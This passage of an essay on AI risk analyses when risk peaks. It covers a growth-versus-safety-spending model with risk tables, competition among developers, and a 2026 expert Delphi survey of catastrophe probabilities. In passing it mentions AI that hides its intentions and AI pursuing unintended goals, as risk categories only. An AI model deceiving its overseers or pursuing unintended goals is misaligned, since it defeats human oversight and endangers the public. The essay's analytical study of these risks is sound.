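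Suppose society stays at each of the four levels after the first for either ten or five years. If safety spending adjusts immediately, faster growth halves the time at each level and roughly halves the cumulative risk. The result changes if spending always lags by ten years, because it is then one level out of date at the slower pace and two levels out of date at the faster pace.

| | Ten years at each level | Five years at each level |
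|---|---|---|
| Safety spending adjusts at once | 8.9% | 4.6% |
| Safety spending is ten years behind | 32.3% | 50.2% |

Faster growth lowers cumulative risk if the danger depends on the level of technology, safety measures are effective, and people pay for them in time. Growth also helps by speeding up safety technology along with everything else. Aschenbrenner and Trammell conclude that acceleration usually raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself creates danger.

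The clearest case of the second exception is a risk that comes from a single step. Suppose that society at some point has to hand important tasks to a new kind of AI, with a 5% chance of catastrophe. If speed does not affect this chance, the total risks with immediate spending become 13.5% for the slower path and 9.3% for the faster one, so the faster path is still safer. If haste raises the chance of catastrophe at this step above about 9.3% on the faster path, the slower path becomes safer.

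Brundage thinks competition makes AI developers skip safety work, which fits the exceptions better than the favourable case. But he expects that effective AI governance would cost very little compared with what companies are spending on AI itself. If he is right, a society can afford better safeguards without first becoming much richer. The obstacle is that companies and states each hope to gain by moving first, and economic growth alone does not remove that incentive.

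The model is more persuasive for dangers that money can reduce, such as natural epidemics or old software. It is less informative about AI that hides its intentions, because researchers may not know which safety measures to fund.

### What 272 experts expected

The largest recent survey to compare different AI risks does not establish when those risks will peak. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous estimates and reasons, saw those of their peers and could revise their own. They assessed 24 risks and gave probabilities of harm only for those within their expertise.

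The experts considered two scenarios for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. In the first, governments and companies would continue their existing practices, and in the second, they would also take practical, cost-effective measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equally serious damage to something like democracy. The table gives the average probabilities for the risks closest to the seven cases.

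| Risk | Existing practices | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |

These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. A cyberattack about ten times as damaging as NotPetya would count even if nobody died. The risks also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some catastrophes more than once. Participants in forecasting tournaments estimated the probability of a much larger catastrophe by 2030, such as one that kills 800 million people, at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

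The experts expected practical measures to reduce every risk, but the size of the reduction is hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The experts also disagreed about priorities. When each could choose three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

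Saeri and colleagues' probabilities all cover the same five years and are not split into periods before and after transformative AI. If Brundage is right that digital AGI will arrive by the end of 2027, more than half of that interval comes after it, but if Kreps is right, the whole interval comes before. The 21% probability for weapons and cyberattacks corresponds to about 4.6% a year if the risk is constant, but it could equally come from four fairly safe years and one very dangerous year.

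A survey could distinguish the risk in each period by asking experts for the annual risk at specified stages, such as the year before AI can do most AI research, the year after, and ten years after that. It would also have to use the same definition of catastrophe at every stage and ask each expert to assume that no catastrophe had happened earlier. Because the experts weren't asked such questions, their answers support urgent work on several dangers before 2031 but can't be used to rank the years that follow by risk.
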